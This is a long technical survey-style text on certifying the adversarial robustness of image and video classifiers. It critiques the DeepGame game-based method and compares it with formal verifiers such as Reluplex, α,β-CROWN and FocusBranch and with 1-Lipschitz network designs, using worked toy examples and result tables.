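The repaired argument, which checks a smaller ball, also works inside a single feature, where the ball has to shrink less. Half the L2 diagonal of a grid cell is 27.7τ for all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 picture, but only 8.8τ for a feature with a tenth of them. But the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of entries in the feature, which is about 307 here.

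### A ship and a speed limit

Wu and colleagues tried the competitive game on a CIFAR-10 image that their network labelled "ship". They used a saliency map to divide the image into ten features, and the most influential ones roughly traced the ship's outline. In each round, Monte Carlo tree search reduced the distance to the nearest known misclassified image for every feature, and the largest of these distances became the upper bound on feature robustness.

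| Round | Upper bound (L2) | Feature that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | Feature 4 |
| 2 | 1.94 | Feature 8 |
| 3 | 1.75 | Feature 9 |

After three rounds, every feature contained an error within 1.75. In each of Features 1 to 3, changing a single entry was enough to alter the label. The lower bound rose from 0.42 to 0.56 over the three rounds, although the text also gives 0.48 as the distance at which at least one feature is still robust. With either figure, the upper bound is more than three times the lower bound.

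The run does not establish which feature is the most robust. The last column changes every round because the search keeps finding closer errors in whichever feature was leading. To show that Feature 9 is the most robust, its lower bound would have to exceed the upper bounds of the other nine, but the highest lower bound, 0.56, belongs to Feature 4.

The other run used a "speed limit 70" sign from GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign pictures, again with ten features. Using alpha-beta pruning, Wu and colleagues found that changing one pixel in any of Features 1 to 5 could cause an error, with Feature 1 fragile above a distance of 0.79. In at least one of the other features, they found no error within the limit. They conclude that this picture has a robust feature and that Player I wins, so they show no upper bound. Running times varied from seconds for small features to hours for large ones.

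### The partition sets much of the score

Splitting a feature in two never lowers feature robustness, because each half gives Player II fewer options than the whole did. In the toy example, the L2 score is 0.358 with one feature and 0.8 with two, although the classifier and the input are the same. If every pixel of a handwritten digit were its own feature, some corner pixel would almost certainly be unable to change the label by itself, even going from black to white, so the picture would have a "robust feature" however fragile the network was.

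A saliency map makes this worse because it sorts the pixels by influence before the game begins. The last groups hold the pixels that the network hardly uses, so errors are probably hardest to cause there. Both runs fit this pattern. The game's results therefore partly repeat information that was already in the saliency map.

Wu and colleagues present the free choice of partition as a strength because the method then works with any kind of feature and with inputs other than images. That is reasonable for questions about particular parts, such as whether a sign or its background is more fragile. But the score is specific to the partition, so comparing two networks requires the same partition for both, which superpixels or SIFT can provide. A saliency map gives each network its own partition, so a difference in score may come from the partition alone.

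### What random play can establish

In the traffic-sign run, the feature was judged robust because the search found no adversarial example. Unless that search explored the entire tree, the result is no stronger than a failed attack.

Wu and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that the game is finite, so a completed search would settle the matter for grid points. They report that computation always ends within minutes when the search limit d is small. But a small d weakens the conclusion, because a feature then counts as robust if it has no error close by.

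Even when random play finds errors, they may not give a valid upper bound in the competitive game. In the cooperative game, any error gives a valid upper bound because both players want the nearest one. Wu and colleagues apply the same argument to the competitive game, but it fails there because a random Player I may choose features badly and let Player II reach an error at a smaller distance than optimal play would allow.

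In the toy example, with x1 and x2 as separate features and τ = 0.1, random play might raise x1 twice and x2 three times, whichever feature Player I names first. Both of Player I's opening moves then lead to the error at (0.3, 0.5), and the program records an upper bound of 0.361, although the true score is 0.8. The ship run avoids this mistake because it searches each feature separately. The distance to an error inside Feature 4 is a valid upper bound on that feature's radius, and the largest of ten such bounds is a valid upper bound on the score.

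### Adding moves or measuring the straight line

The recursion adds up the lengths of successive moves, while the game's reward is the direct distance from the original input to the final one. Wu and colleagues state that the two give the same value, and Wu's thesis repeats both definitions unchanged, but whether the values agree depends on what counts as a move.

Each move in the game changes one entry by τ, so it has length τ in L1, L2 and L∞ alike. Adding up the lengths of the moves therefore only counts steps, which amounts to measuring in L1 whichever norm is chosen. If the toy input is treated as a single feature, again with τ = 0.1, the smallest sum is 0.4, at (0.1, 0.6), which is four steps away, whereas the smallest straight L2 distance is 0.361, at (0.3, 0.5), which is five steps away.

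The recursion itself allows longer moves, so Player II may change a whole feature at once. The sum then causes no problem, because a single jump is a straight line. But the game still differs from the recursion, because Player I can switch to another feature after each small step.

Suppose a classifier makes an error once x1 reaches 0.3 or x2 reaches 0.4, and the input starts at (0, 0) with τ = 0.1. The features' radii are 0.3 and 0.4, so the recursion gives 0.4. In the game, Player I can name x1 until it reaches 0.2 and then name only x2. Player II can delay by stepping back, but the only error it can reach is at (0.2, 0.4), an L2 distance of 0.447. The gap is wider in L1, where the game gives 0.6 and the recursion gives 0.4.

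The claimed equality is therefore false in general, and not only for L2. The published runs avoid this problem because they take the largest of the separate radii. That definition is also better, since its result is easier to interpret than a number that Player I can increase by taking detours. But it leaves the second player little to do, because the program solves ten ordinary nearest-error problems, one per feature, and picks the largest answer.

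### From pixels to motion

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, applied the game to video, with optical flows as the features. An optical flow describes the apparent motion between two consecutive frames, giving each pixel a horizontal velocity u and a vertical velocity v. If a moving point keeps its brightness, then approximately

f_x·u + f_y·v + f_t = 0,

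where f_x, f_y and f_t are the rates at which brightness changes across the picture, down it and over time. One equation cannot fix two unknowns, so flow algorithms make further assumptions, for instance about neighbouring pixels.

Player I chooses a flow, and so a moment in the video. Player II changes one entry of that flow by τ. The program then applies the altered flow to the original frames and gives the result to the network. Both players want the nearest error, so the game is cooperative and its value is a safe radius, measured in flows instead of pixels. The same division of moves between the players could show which moment of a video is most robust, but the published runs do not compute that score.

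The network they tested combines VGG16, which processes each frame, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the frames in order. It classifies human actions in UCF101, a standard video set. One barely noticeable change to the flows turned "long jump" into "floor gymnastics" with 86.10% confidence. A gradient-based search supplied the upper bounds and A* the lower ones. Wu's thesis gives both for two videos:

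| Video | Upper bound (L2) | Lower bound (L2) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer throw | 5670.31 | 52.95 | 107 |
| Floor gymnastics | 2100.45 | 146.61 | 14 |

Computing the gradients took about half an hour per frame, after which each upper bound took 20 iterations. The lower bounds took 1,000 iterations for the hammer throw and 1,500 for the gymnastics, and a single update could take hours once the tree had grown.

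The evidence does not support Wu and Kwiatkowska's claim that every change within the lower bound is absolutely safe. Their Lipschitz constants limit how fast the scores change with the pixels, but the grid lies in the space of flows. Connecting the two requires a limit on how fast the frames change with the flow. That limit depends on the flow algorithm, and they do not specify how the frames and the flow are related.

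The search also seems too short. A* uses the same estimate of the remaining distance at every position, so it always expands the position nearest the start. A single flow for a frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 entries, so about 100,000 positions are one step from the start. The published algorithm expands one position per iteration, so 1,000 iterations would not cover even these. A lower bound of 52.95 would then hold only if one step were several dozen units long.

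Large changes to the picture can also leave the flows almost unchanged. Brightening a frame barely alters the flow, but the network still receives the brighter pixels, and a ball around the original flows does not limit how much they change. Wu and Kwiatkowska therefore analysed brightness separately, with a game in which each move brightens a whole frame, and reported a lower bound of 548.68 for the hammer throw after ten iterations. They see it as an advantage that flow distance ignores changes that do not affect the action.

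## The case for proving robustness from the network's weights

The game tests a network mainly by trying inputs. Its lower bounds use the weights only indirectly, through Lipschitz constants that someone else has to supply. Formal verifiers work directly from the weights. Their developers treat a network as a long but completely known formula, so anyone with the weights can reason about every input in a ball at once, without a grid.

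For ReLU networks, this reasoning relies on each neuron having two phases. A neuron is active when its input is zero or more, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, in which case it outputs 0. Fixing the phase of every neuron turns the whole network into a linear function, and the worst input for a linear function is easy to find. But a network with 512 ReLU neurons, which is small by current standards, has up to 2⁵¹² combinations of phases, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Much of the work on verification consists of ways to avoid checking them one at a time.

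### Two neurons that cancel

A network with two neurons is enough to compare the main methods. It takes a single number x, and the input to verify is x = 0. One neuron computes a = relu(x) and the other computes b = relu(x), where relu(x) is short for max(0, x). Class A scores 0.1 + a and class B scores b, so the margin is

0.1 + a − b.

Because a and b are always equal, the margin is 0.1 for every x, and no change to the input alters the label. But a general method handles the two neurons separately, as it would in a large network, and has to derive that they cancel.

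The Lipschitz argument uses only a bound on how fast each score can change, which here is 1 per unit of x. The margin might therefore shrink by 2 per unit, so a margin of 0.1 gives a guaranteed radius of 0.1/2 = 0.05. A verifier instead tries to show that the margin stays positive for every x from −ε to ε, for some chosen ε.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

The first verifiers translated the network into a list of constraints and used a general-purpose solver to search for an input that satisfies them all and gets the wrong label. If the solver shows that none exists, the ball is safe. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a method of this kind from 2010, which its developers tried on networks with fewer than ten neurons. Huang, Ruan and Wu, who co-wrote the survey, also helped to develop the game.

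Reluplex, from 2017, made the approach practical for larger networks. It is an SMT solver, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Reluplex first sets the ReLU equations aside and solves the remaining linear constraints with the simplex method, a standard algorithm. It then repairs the ReLU equations that the solution violates.

In the two-neuron network with ε = 0.3, a counterexample needs 0.1 + a ≤ b. The linear step might return x = 0, a = 0 and b = 0.1, which violates b = relu(x). Raising x to 0.1 repairs b but violates a = relu(x), and raising a to 0.1 then requires b to be at least 0.2. When such repairs go on for too long, Reluplex splits the problem by phase. If x ≥ 0, then a and b both equal x, and a counterexample would need 0.1 + x ≤ x. If x < 0, both are 0, and it would need 0.1 ≤ 0. Both cases are impossible, so the ball is safe, and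 the same argument works for any ε.

The game grew out of this work. In 2017, Huang and colleagues at Oxford released DLV, a program that exhaustively searched a finite set of changes, layer by layer, and used the SMT solver Z3 to connect one layer to the next. According to the survey, the later game-based programs made this search easier with Monte Carlo tree search.

### Encoding the phases as switches

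Another way to pose the problem is as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The survey credits an early version for ReLU networks to Lomuscio and Maganti. Each neuron gets a switch t that is either 0 or 1. For the second neuron of the example, the constraints are

b ≥ x, b ≥ 0, b ≤ x + M·t, b ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is a large constant. When t = 0, the first and third constraints force b = x, so the neuron is active. When t = 1, the second and fourth force b = 0. The solver minimises 0.1 + a − b under these constraints, together with the matching ones for a, and finds 0.1.

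Huang and colleagues write that M can be treated as infinite. This keeps the encoding correct but slows the solver. Solvers typically get a quick lower bound by first letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1, then force them to whole numbers only where necessary. With M = ε, the smallest value that works here, this bound on the margin is 0.1 − ε/2, but with M = 1 it is −0.4, however small the ball is. Good estimates of each neuron's range therefore greatly reduce the splitting the solver has to do.

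The encoding can also compute the safe radius directly. The solver minimises the distance from the original input to a misclassified one, and L∞ distance fits easily because linear constraints can express it. But M must now cover the whole region where the nearest error might lie, so the quick bounds are looser than for a small ball.

### Following ranges through the layers

Computing an exact answer is NP-hard, as noted in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), so researchers also developed less computationally demanding methods that only bound it. These use a relaxation, an easier problem that covers everything the network can do and possibly some things it can't. The ball is safe if the relaxation contains no error, but otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never make that error.

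Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of these methods, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026). It computes the lowest and highest value each neuron can take, then uses those ranges to compute the ranges in the next layer. In the example, a and b both lie between 0 and ε, so the margin is at least 0.1 + 0 − ε = 0.1 − ε, which proves safety for any ε below 0.1. The bound is loose because it combines a = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with b = ε, which requires x = ε.

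Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. Between −ε and ε, the graph of relu(x) lies below the straight line (x + ε)/2 and above the line αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. A lower bound on the margin needs the lower line for a and the upper line for b:

0.1 + a − b ≥ 0.1 + αx − (x + ε)/2 = 0.1 − ε/2 + (α − ½)·x.

With α = ½, the bound no longer depends on x and equals 0.1 − ε/2 throughout the ball, which proves safety for any ε below 0.2. With α = 0 or α = 1, the worst case over x is 0.1 − ε, no better than the interval bound.

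Several well-known methods differ in their choice of slope. FastLin uses parallel lines above and below each neuron, which is ideal here. CROWN allows the two lines to have different slopes and also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the lower slopes by gradient ascent to make the bound as high as possible. In a deep network, these methods substitute the lines backwards, layer by layer, until the margin has a lower bound that is linear in the input. The final step minimizes this linear function over a ball, using the same measures of the weights as for the straight boundary in the first toy classifier, so the methods work for L1, L2 and L∞.

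No relaxation that treats the two neurons separately can improve on 0.1 − ε/2. At x = 0, the smallest convex region containing the graph of relu(x) includes every output from 0 to ε/2. Any such relaxation must therefore allow a = 0 together with b = ε/2, although both are 0 in the real network. Zonotopes, the centre-symmetric shapes that some verifiers use to track sets of values, give the same bound.

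### Splitting until the bounds are good enough

Branch and bound combines quickly computed bounds with the case splits of the older solvers. The program first bounds the margin for the whole ball and stops if the bound is positive. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose phase is undecided, creates a subproblem for each phase, and bounds each one. It discards a subproblem once the bound proves it safe, and it stops if it finds a real counterexample in any subproblem. In the worst case it still visits every combination of phases, but a good bound can remove a huge number of them at once. In a small ball, many neurons stay in one phase throughout, so the program never has to split on them.

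According to the survey, Bunel and colleagues presented SMT solving and mixed-integer programming as special cases of this scheme. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* describes complete verifiers in general the same way.

The best-known program of this type is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2025 edition of the field's annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reproduce its developers' account of how it works. The α stands for the adjustable slopes. The β concerns splits. Suppose the program splits on the first neuron of the example and takes the branch x ≥ 0, so that a = x. The line for b is still (x + ε)/2, and the margin is at least

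0.1 − ε/2 + x/2.

If the program minimised this over the original range, including negative x, it would get only 0.1 − ε. But x is never negative on this branch, so subtracting β·x, for any β ≥ 0, keeps the bound valid. With β = ½, the minimum over the original range rises to 0.1 − ε/2. The program can therefore use the split without solving a separate linear program.

That is still short of the true 0.1, because the line for b allows for the second neuron being inactive. Recomputing that neuron's range on this branch gives 0 to ε, so it must be active too. Then b equals x, and the bound rises to 0.1. The other branch works the same way. In 2025, the developers added a step that tightens ranges inside the network after each split. They report that it more than halved the time needed to verify functions that certify a control system's stability.

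The program also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that always hold for the real network but that the relaxation can violate. In the example, a ≥ b is such a constraint. Because it links the two neurons, adding it lets the program prove a margin of 0.1 without any split.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Proves safety for |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constants of the two scores | 0.1 − 2ε | ε below 0.05 |
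| Intervals | 0.1 − ε | ε below 0.1 |
| Best linear relaxation of each neuron | 0.1 − ε/2 | ε below 0.2 |
| Splitting on the sign of x | 0.1 | every ε |

Current tools still use the older ideas. For small networks, α,β-CROWN switches to mixed-integer programming and uses its own bounds to keep the constants M small. NeuralSAT, another 2025 entrant, follows the design of SMT solvers and learns from each failed combination of phases. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, splits input ranges on small problems and neuron phases on larger ReLU networks.

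### From a yes or no to a radius

Each verifier query covers one ball, but repeated queries can narrow down the safe radius by bisection, testing the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds each time, as in the first toy classifier. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that also handles time limits. There, a counterexample lowers the upper bound to its own distance from the input, which may be well below the midpoint. Starting from an interval of width 1, ten answers give a precision of 0.001.

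If the verifier runs out of time at the midpoint, both bounds stay the same. The procedure then tries a radius one quarter of the way up the interval, followed by one at three quarters, because smaller balls are usually easier to prove safe and larger ones are more likely to contain an easily found error.

A complete verifier run inside a bisection loop gives both an upper and a lower bound, and both improve with time. Wu and colleagues presented this as an advantage of the game over the verifiers of 2018, and the survey likewise lists the game under "converging" bounds and the constraint solvers under yes-or-no answers. The game did have this advantage over methods that make one pass through the network and stop, such as FastLin and CROWN, but it has no such advantage over a complete verifier with bisection. Each of the verifier's proofs also covers the whole ball, whereas the game's lower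 bound covers only grid points until the margin tests extend it.

Bisection with an incomplete verifier finds only the largest radius that the verifier can prove safe. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) starts with an upper end of 0.01, raises it exponentially until the proof fails, and then bisects. Its algorithm labels the result the maximum safe radius, but the true maximum may be larger. On the two-neuron network, the same procedure would settle at 0.1 with intervals and at 0.2 with linear relaxation, although no error exists at any distance. Because a proof can fail even when there is no counterexample, the upper end of such a search doesn't show where the errors are.

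### Remembering failed combinations

Bisection runs many very similar queries, and verifiers usually start each one from scratch. Elsaleh and colleagues instead store what they call conflicts, which are combinations of phases that the verifier has shown no counterexample can have. In the two-neuron network, "first neuron active, second neuron inactive" is a conflict. A verifier that has stored it can set the second neuron to active as soon as it sets the first to active.

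A conflict from a large ball remains valid in any smaller ball around the same input, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. A conflict from a small ball may not hold in a larger one, so each query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with larger radii. This limits the benefit, because all queries after a successful proof have larger radii and cannot use its conflicts. The reusable conflicts come from queries that ended in a counterexample or a timeout.

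The researchers added this memory to Marabou, a branch-and-bound verifier, and computed L∞ radii for 1,000 handwritten digits to a precision of 0.001. The network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

| | Average time per image | Images solved within the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without reuse | 315.6 s | 160 |
| With reuse | 233.5 s | 185 |

The speed-up is 1.35 times. The 1.9 figure in the paper's abstract comes from another experiment, in which the verifier divided difficult input regions into smaller ones. Each smaller region inherits all the conflicts of the region it came from, so more of those conflicts are useful.

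Even with reuse, more than four fifths of the images did not reach the required precision, a gap of at most 0.001 between the upper and lower bounds, in time. Their bounds are still valid, since the procedure returns the current interval when it stops.

### Counting changed pixels

Most verifiers work with L∞, partly because an L∞ ball is just a separate range for each input entry. L0 is harder because an attacker who may change five pixels of a handwritten digit can choose among about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels and set the chosen pixels to any value. The game offers no guarantees for L0. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound over the positions of the changed pixels.

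Their method starts from a linear lower bound on the margin. Because the bound is linear, each pixel can lower it by at most a fixed amount, and the worst attack on k pixels changes the k pixels with the largest amounts. Suppose the bound is 0.8 on the unaltered image, four pixels can lower it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attacker may change two. In the worst case the bound falls to 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the first attempt to prove robustness fails.

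The program then splits the problem into cases, each requiring a particular pixel to be among those changed. If it is the third pixel, the worst case is 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is safe. If it is the fourth, the worst case is 0.2, which is also safe. These two cases cover every pair of pixels except the first and second. The program checks that pair with a mixed-integer solver, which either proves it safe or finds an adversarial example. In practice, the program also recomputes the linear bound for each case, which usually tightens it.

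Fixing one pixel at a time creates many cases, so FocusBranch can also use groups of pixels and require at least a certain number of the changed pixels to lie in a given group. It chooses the groups so that together they cover every possibility. Before starting, it tests a sample of cases to estimate which way of splitting will take the least time.

Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 image classifiers with 384 to 34,688 neurons. They left out images for which an attack had already found an error within the budget. Most runs had a 30-minute limit.

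| Pixels the attacker may change | Cases tested | Cases proved safe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

At five pixels, the strongest earlier verifier proved 375 of the same 740 cases. Only part of the gain comes from the new way of splitting. FocusBranch also runs many subproblems at once on a graphics processor, which the earlier program can't do, and its developers mainly credit this for the gain on convolutional networks. On one fully connected network, they switched off each kind of splitting in turn. The full method proved 61 of 70 cases, and the two reduced versions proved 49 and 56.

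Because L0 distances are whole numbers, a few queries can determine the radius exactly. If the program proves that five changes are safe and an attack succeeds with six, the maximum safe radius is 6. For colour pictures, FocusBranch counts pixels rather than entries, so changing all three colour values of one pixel counts as one change.

### Exact distance to a curved boundary

Some networks replace the ReLU function with a power, such as the square or the cube. Their scores are then polynomials in the input, and Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, use algebra to compute the L2 distance to the decision boundary without any bisection. Let B(x) be the score of a rival class minus the score of the original class, and let ξ be the input. The nearest boundary point x must satisfy

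B(x) = 0 and x − ξ + λ·∇B(x) = 0,

where ∇B is the gradient of B and λ is an extra unknown number. The second equation means that the straight line from the input meets the boundary at a right angle. With n input entries, this gives n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns.

Suppose the boundary is the circle x1² + x2² = 1 and the input is (0.5, 0). A line from the input meets the circle at right angles at two points, (1, 0), which is 0.5 away, and (−1, 0), which is 1.5 away. The safe radius is the smaller distance, 0.5. An ellipse has four such candidate points for a typical input, though some may have complex coordinates and so not lie in the real plane.

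To find the candidates for a larger network, the researchers use homotopy continuation. It starts from a similar system of equations whose solutions are known, gradually changes it into the system to be solved, and tracks every solution as it moves. Since this finds all isolated solutions, the nearest real-valued one gives the safe radius. The program does this once for each rival class and takes the smallest distance. Each run can ignore the other classes, because if a third class were ahead at the point where the original class and the rival tie, it would already have overtaken the original class closer to the input.

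The number of solutions to follow measures the cost. For a network with one hidden layer and power d, it is

d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m − 1)),

where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. With cubes this gives 9, 21 and 45 for m = 2, 3 and 4, and about 3 × 10²³⁶ for m = 784, the number of pixels in a handwritten digit. With squares, the count is only 2m, or 1,568 for the same picture. Alexandr and colleagues describe the difficulty as growing exponentially with width, but their own formula shows that a single layer of squares is an exception. A second layer of squares removes the exception. If both layers are at least as wide as the input, the count is 2·(3ⁿ − 1) for n inputs.

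The largest networks in their tables have ten inputs. For a simplified form of the attention mechanism used in language models, the count at that size was at most 1,155, compared with 3,069 for an arbitrary cubic boundary. A network's structure can therefore make the exact problem easier, but the researchers leave much larger networks to future work.

### The game and the verifiers compared

| Method | What it needs | What remains if it stops early | Distances |
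|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | The network's outputs for upper bounds, and Lipschitz constants as well for lower bounds | The nearest error found and a lower bound for grid errors | L1, L2, L∞ |
| Linear bound propagation | The weights | Nothing, but one pass is quick | L0, L1, L2, L∞ |
| Branch and bound with bisection | The weights | The largest radius proved safe and the nearest error found | Mostly L∞ |
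| FocusBranch | The weights | The pixel budgets already decided | L0 |
| Homotopy continuation | The weights of a polynomial network | The nearest boundary point found, which is only an upper bound | L2 |

The game can work without the network's weights, but this helps only with upper bounds, which ordinary attacks also provide. Its lower bounds need Lipschitz constants, which are computed from the weights, and anyone who has the weights can also run a verifier.

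The game's grid argument works the same way for L1, L2 and L∞ distances, whereas *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) observes that most verifiers concentrate on L∞. This is partly habit, since linear bounds can handle all three. Exact solvers, however, have difficulty with L2 because they use linear constraints, which describe L1 and L∞ balls exactly but can only approximate the round L2 ball.

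Huang and colleagues point out that the difficulty depends on the number of hidden neurons for constraint solvers, but on the number of input entries for methods that manipulate the input. For the two-neuron network, splitting on the sign of x takes two cases whatever the value of ε. The game's grid also succeeds, because with τ = 0.05 every grid point passes the margin test, but it needs 41 points for ε = 1 and about ten times as many for ε = 10. For a network with one input and thousands of neurons, the grid would probably take less computation.

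For images, by contrast, a grid-based proof has to account for a vast number of points. An L∞ ball one grid step in radius around a handwritten digit contains up to 3⁷⁸⁴ (about 10³⁷⁴) of them. Marabou found the L∞ robustness radius of 185 such digits to within 0.001.

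## The case for building the guarantee into the classifier

A verifier must work with whatever network it is given, and even a small one can take minutes of computation per picture. Other researchers make the proof easier by training a classifier whose Lipschitz constant they know in advance. Computing a certificate, a radius within which the label provably cannot change, then takes one forward pass, a single evaluation of the network. According to Brau and colleagues, no currently known method provides such a guarantee with less computation.

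### From the margin to a certificate

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, gave an early version of the L2 certificate, a special case of the general formula already applied to the first toy classifier. Suppose the whole list of scores has Lipschitz constant L and the input moves a distance r. The scores then change by some vector of length at most L·r. For a given length, this change hurts class A's lead over class c most if A's score falls and c's rises by the same amount t, while all other scores stay put. The change then has length √2·t and the lead shrinks by 2t, which is √2 times the length. A margin therefore shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the label is safe within

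certified radius = margin / (√2 · L).

If the two highest scores are 1.0 and 0.6 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.283.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version, which multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the last by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors. For the first toy classifier, this avoids the needless factor of √2 and restores the radius of 0.268.

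A large margin alone does not guarantee a large certified radius. Multiplying every score by ten raises both the margin and the Lipschitz constant L tenfold, so the radius stays the same. To enlarge the radius, the designer has to limit L while increasing the margins.

### Layers that preserve length

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. For an ordinary network, that product is usually far larger than the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first number and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2, so the product is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. These overestimates multiply over dozens of layers.

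Most designs avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, so that the product is also 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. An orthogonal matrix, one for which WᵀW is the identity, preserves the length of every vector, so its constant is 1. Avoiding shrinkage matters too, because ten layers that each halve their input would also satisfy a bound of 1 but would leave the classifier with less than a thousandth of the original differences between inputs.

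The steps between the matrices must also have a bounded Lipschitz constant. ReLU has a constant of 1 but sets negative numbers to zero, so many designers replace it with MaxMin, which sorts numbers in pairs and keeps every value. Standard attention layers, the core of transformer networks, can't be used in this design because they have no finite Lipschitz constant.

Brau and colleagues group methods for keeping the weight matrices orthogonal by where they apply the constraint. The oldest approach adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In Parseval networks, this penalty is proportional to the squared size of WᵀW − I, where W is a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. Training otherwise runs as usual, but reducing the classification loss can increase the penalty, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. The certificate then needs a separate upper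 bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant.

Another way is to put the constraint in the layer itself, through a formula that turns any numbers into an orthogonal matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where training adjusts V freely. With V = (1, 2), written as a column, VᵀV is 5 and the formula gives

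| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Row 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

The columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles, so W is orthogonal. It sends the input (3, 1) to (1, −3), and both have length √10. W is a reflection that reverses the direction of V and leaves everything perpendicular to V unchanged. W remains a reflection however training changes V, as long as V's columns stay independent, so ordinary training methods work without modification.

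V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V always gives −I and leaves nothing to learn. Even then, the formula cannot produce every orthogonal matrix. A quarter turn of the plane, for instance, takes two successive reflections. Lai and colleagues accept this limit because their deep networks perform as well as ones with less restricted layers. For convolutions, which apply the same small filter across the image, they move to the frequency domain, where the filter becomes a collection of small matrices, and apply the formula to each.

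The newest method changes the optimiser rather than the layer. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts from orthogonal matrices and makes every update a small rotation, which keeps them orthogonal. An exact rotation requires the exponential of a matrix A, which is slow to compute, but each update is so small that the first few terms of the exponential's series give a close approximation. In two dimensions, a step of 0.01 radians computed as I + A + A²/2 changes lengths by about one part in a billion. These errors add up over many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one once per pass through the training data.

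According to Brau and colleagues, no one has found an optimiser of this kind for convolution filters. Hu and colleagues do without convolution filters, having proved that a filter acting on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign. Their network therefore moves a quarter of its channels by one position (up, down, left or right) and lets the orthogonal matrices mix the channels. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network can no longer relate neighbouring parts of the picture. Shifting all the channels reduces it to 79.0%.

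### Margins are in short supply

A network with Lipschitz constant 1 can still produce useless certificates if its margins are close to zero. It also cannot have large margins everywhere, so training determines which inputs get them. If two pictures with different labels are a distance of 1 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 1, because otherwise the two safe balls would overlap.

Before computing the loss, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·c·L to the score of every incorrect class, where c is the radius they want to certify. In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.6, setting c = 0.5 raises the lower score to 1.307, so training treats the picture as misclassified even though its label is right. This is appropriate because the picture's certified radius is only 0.283, short of the 0.5 requested. But if c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly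 robust but cannot tell classes apart.

A later method rewarded larger margins on every picture at once. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small constant lacks the capacity for this, and that the reward goes to pictures already safe. Their loss includes a factor (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class after a handicap. With β = 2, a picture at p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss and one at p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth, so training focuses on pictures with lower p. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, this loss raised the median certified radius to 0.284, from 0.258 with the standard loss.

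Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect of the constraint with one CIFAR-10 picture. A standard network, ResNet-56, classifies it with a margin of 10.2, but that margin disappears within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 for the same picture, although by the formula its margin is only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of almost 150 per unit of distance, while the 1-Lipschitz network's can never fall faster than √2. The gap between their safe radii may be even wider than these figures suggest, because 0.07 is an upper bound on the ResNet's and 0.24 is a lower bound on the other network's. But this is a single picture. Comparing networks over whole test sets requires certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network both labels correctly and certifies to a stated radius.

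### What the networks certify

Lai and colleagues built BRONet from their mirror layers, and Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt. The figures below are percentages under L2. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network | Test set | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
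| BRONet | ImageNet | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

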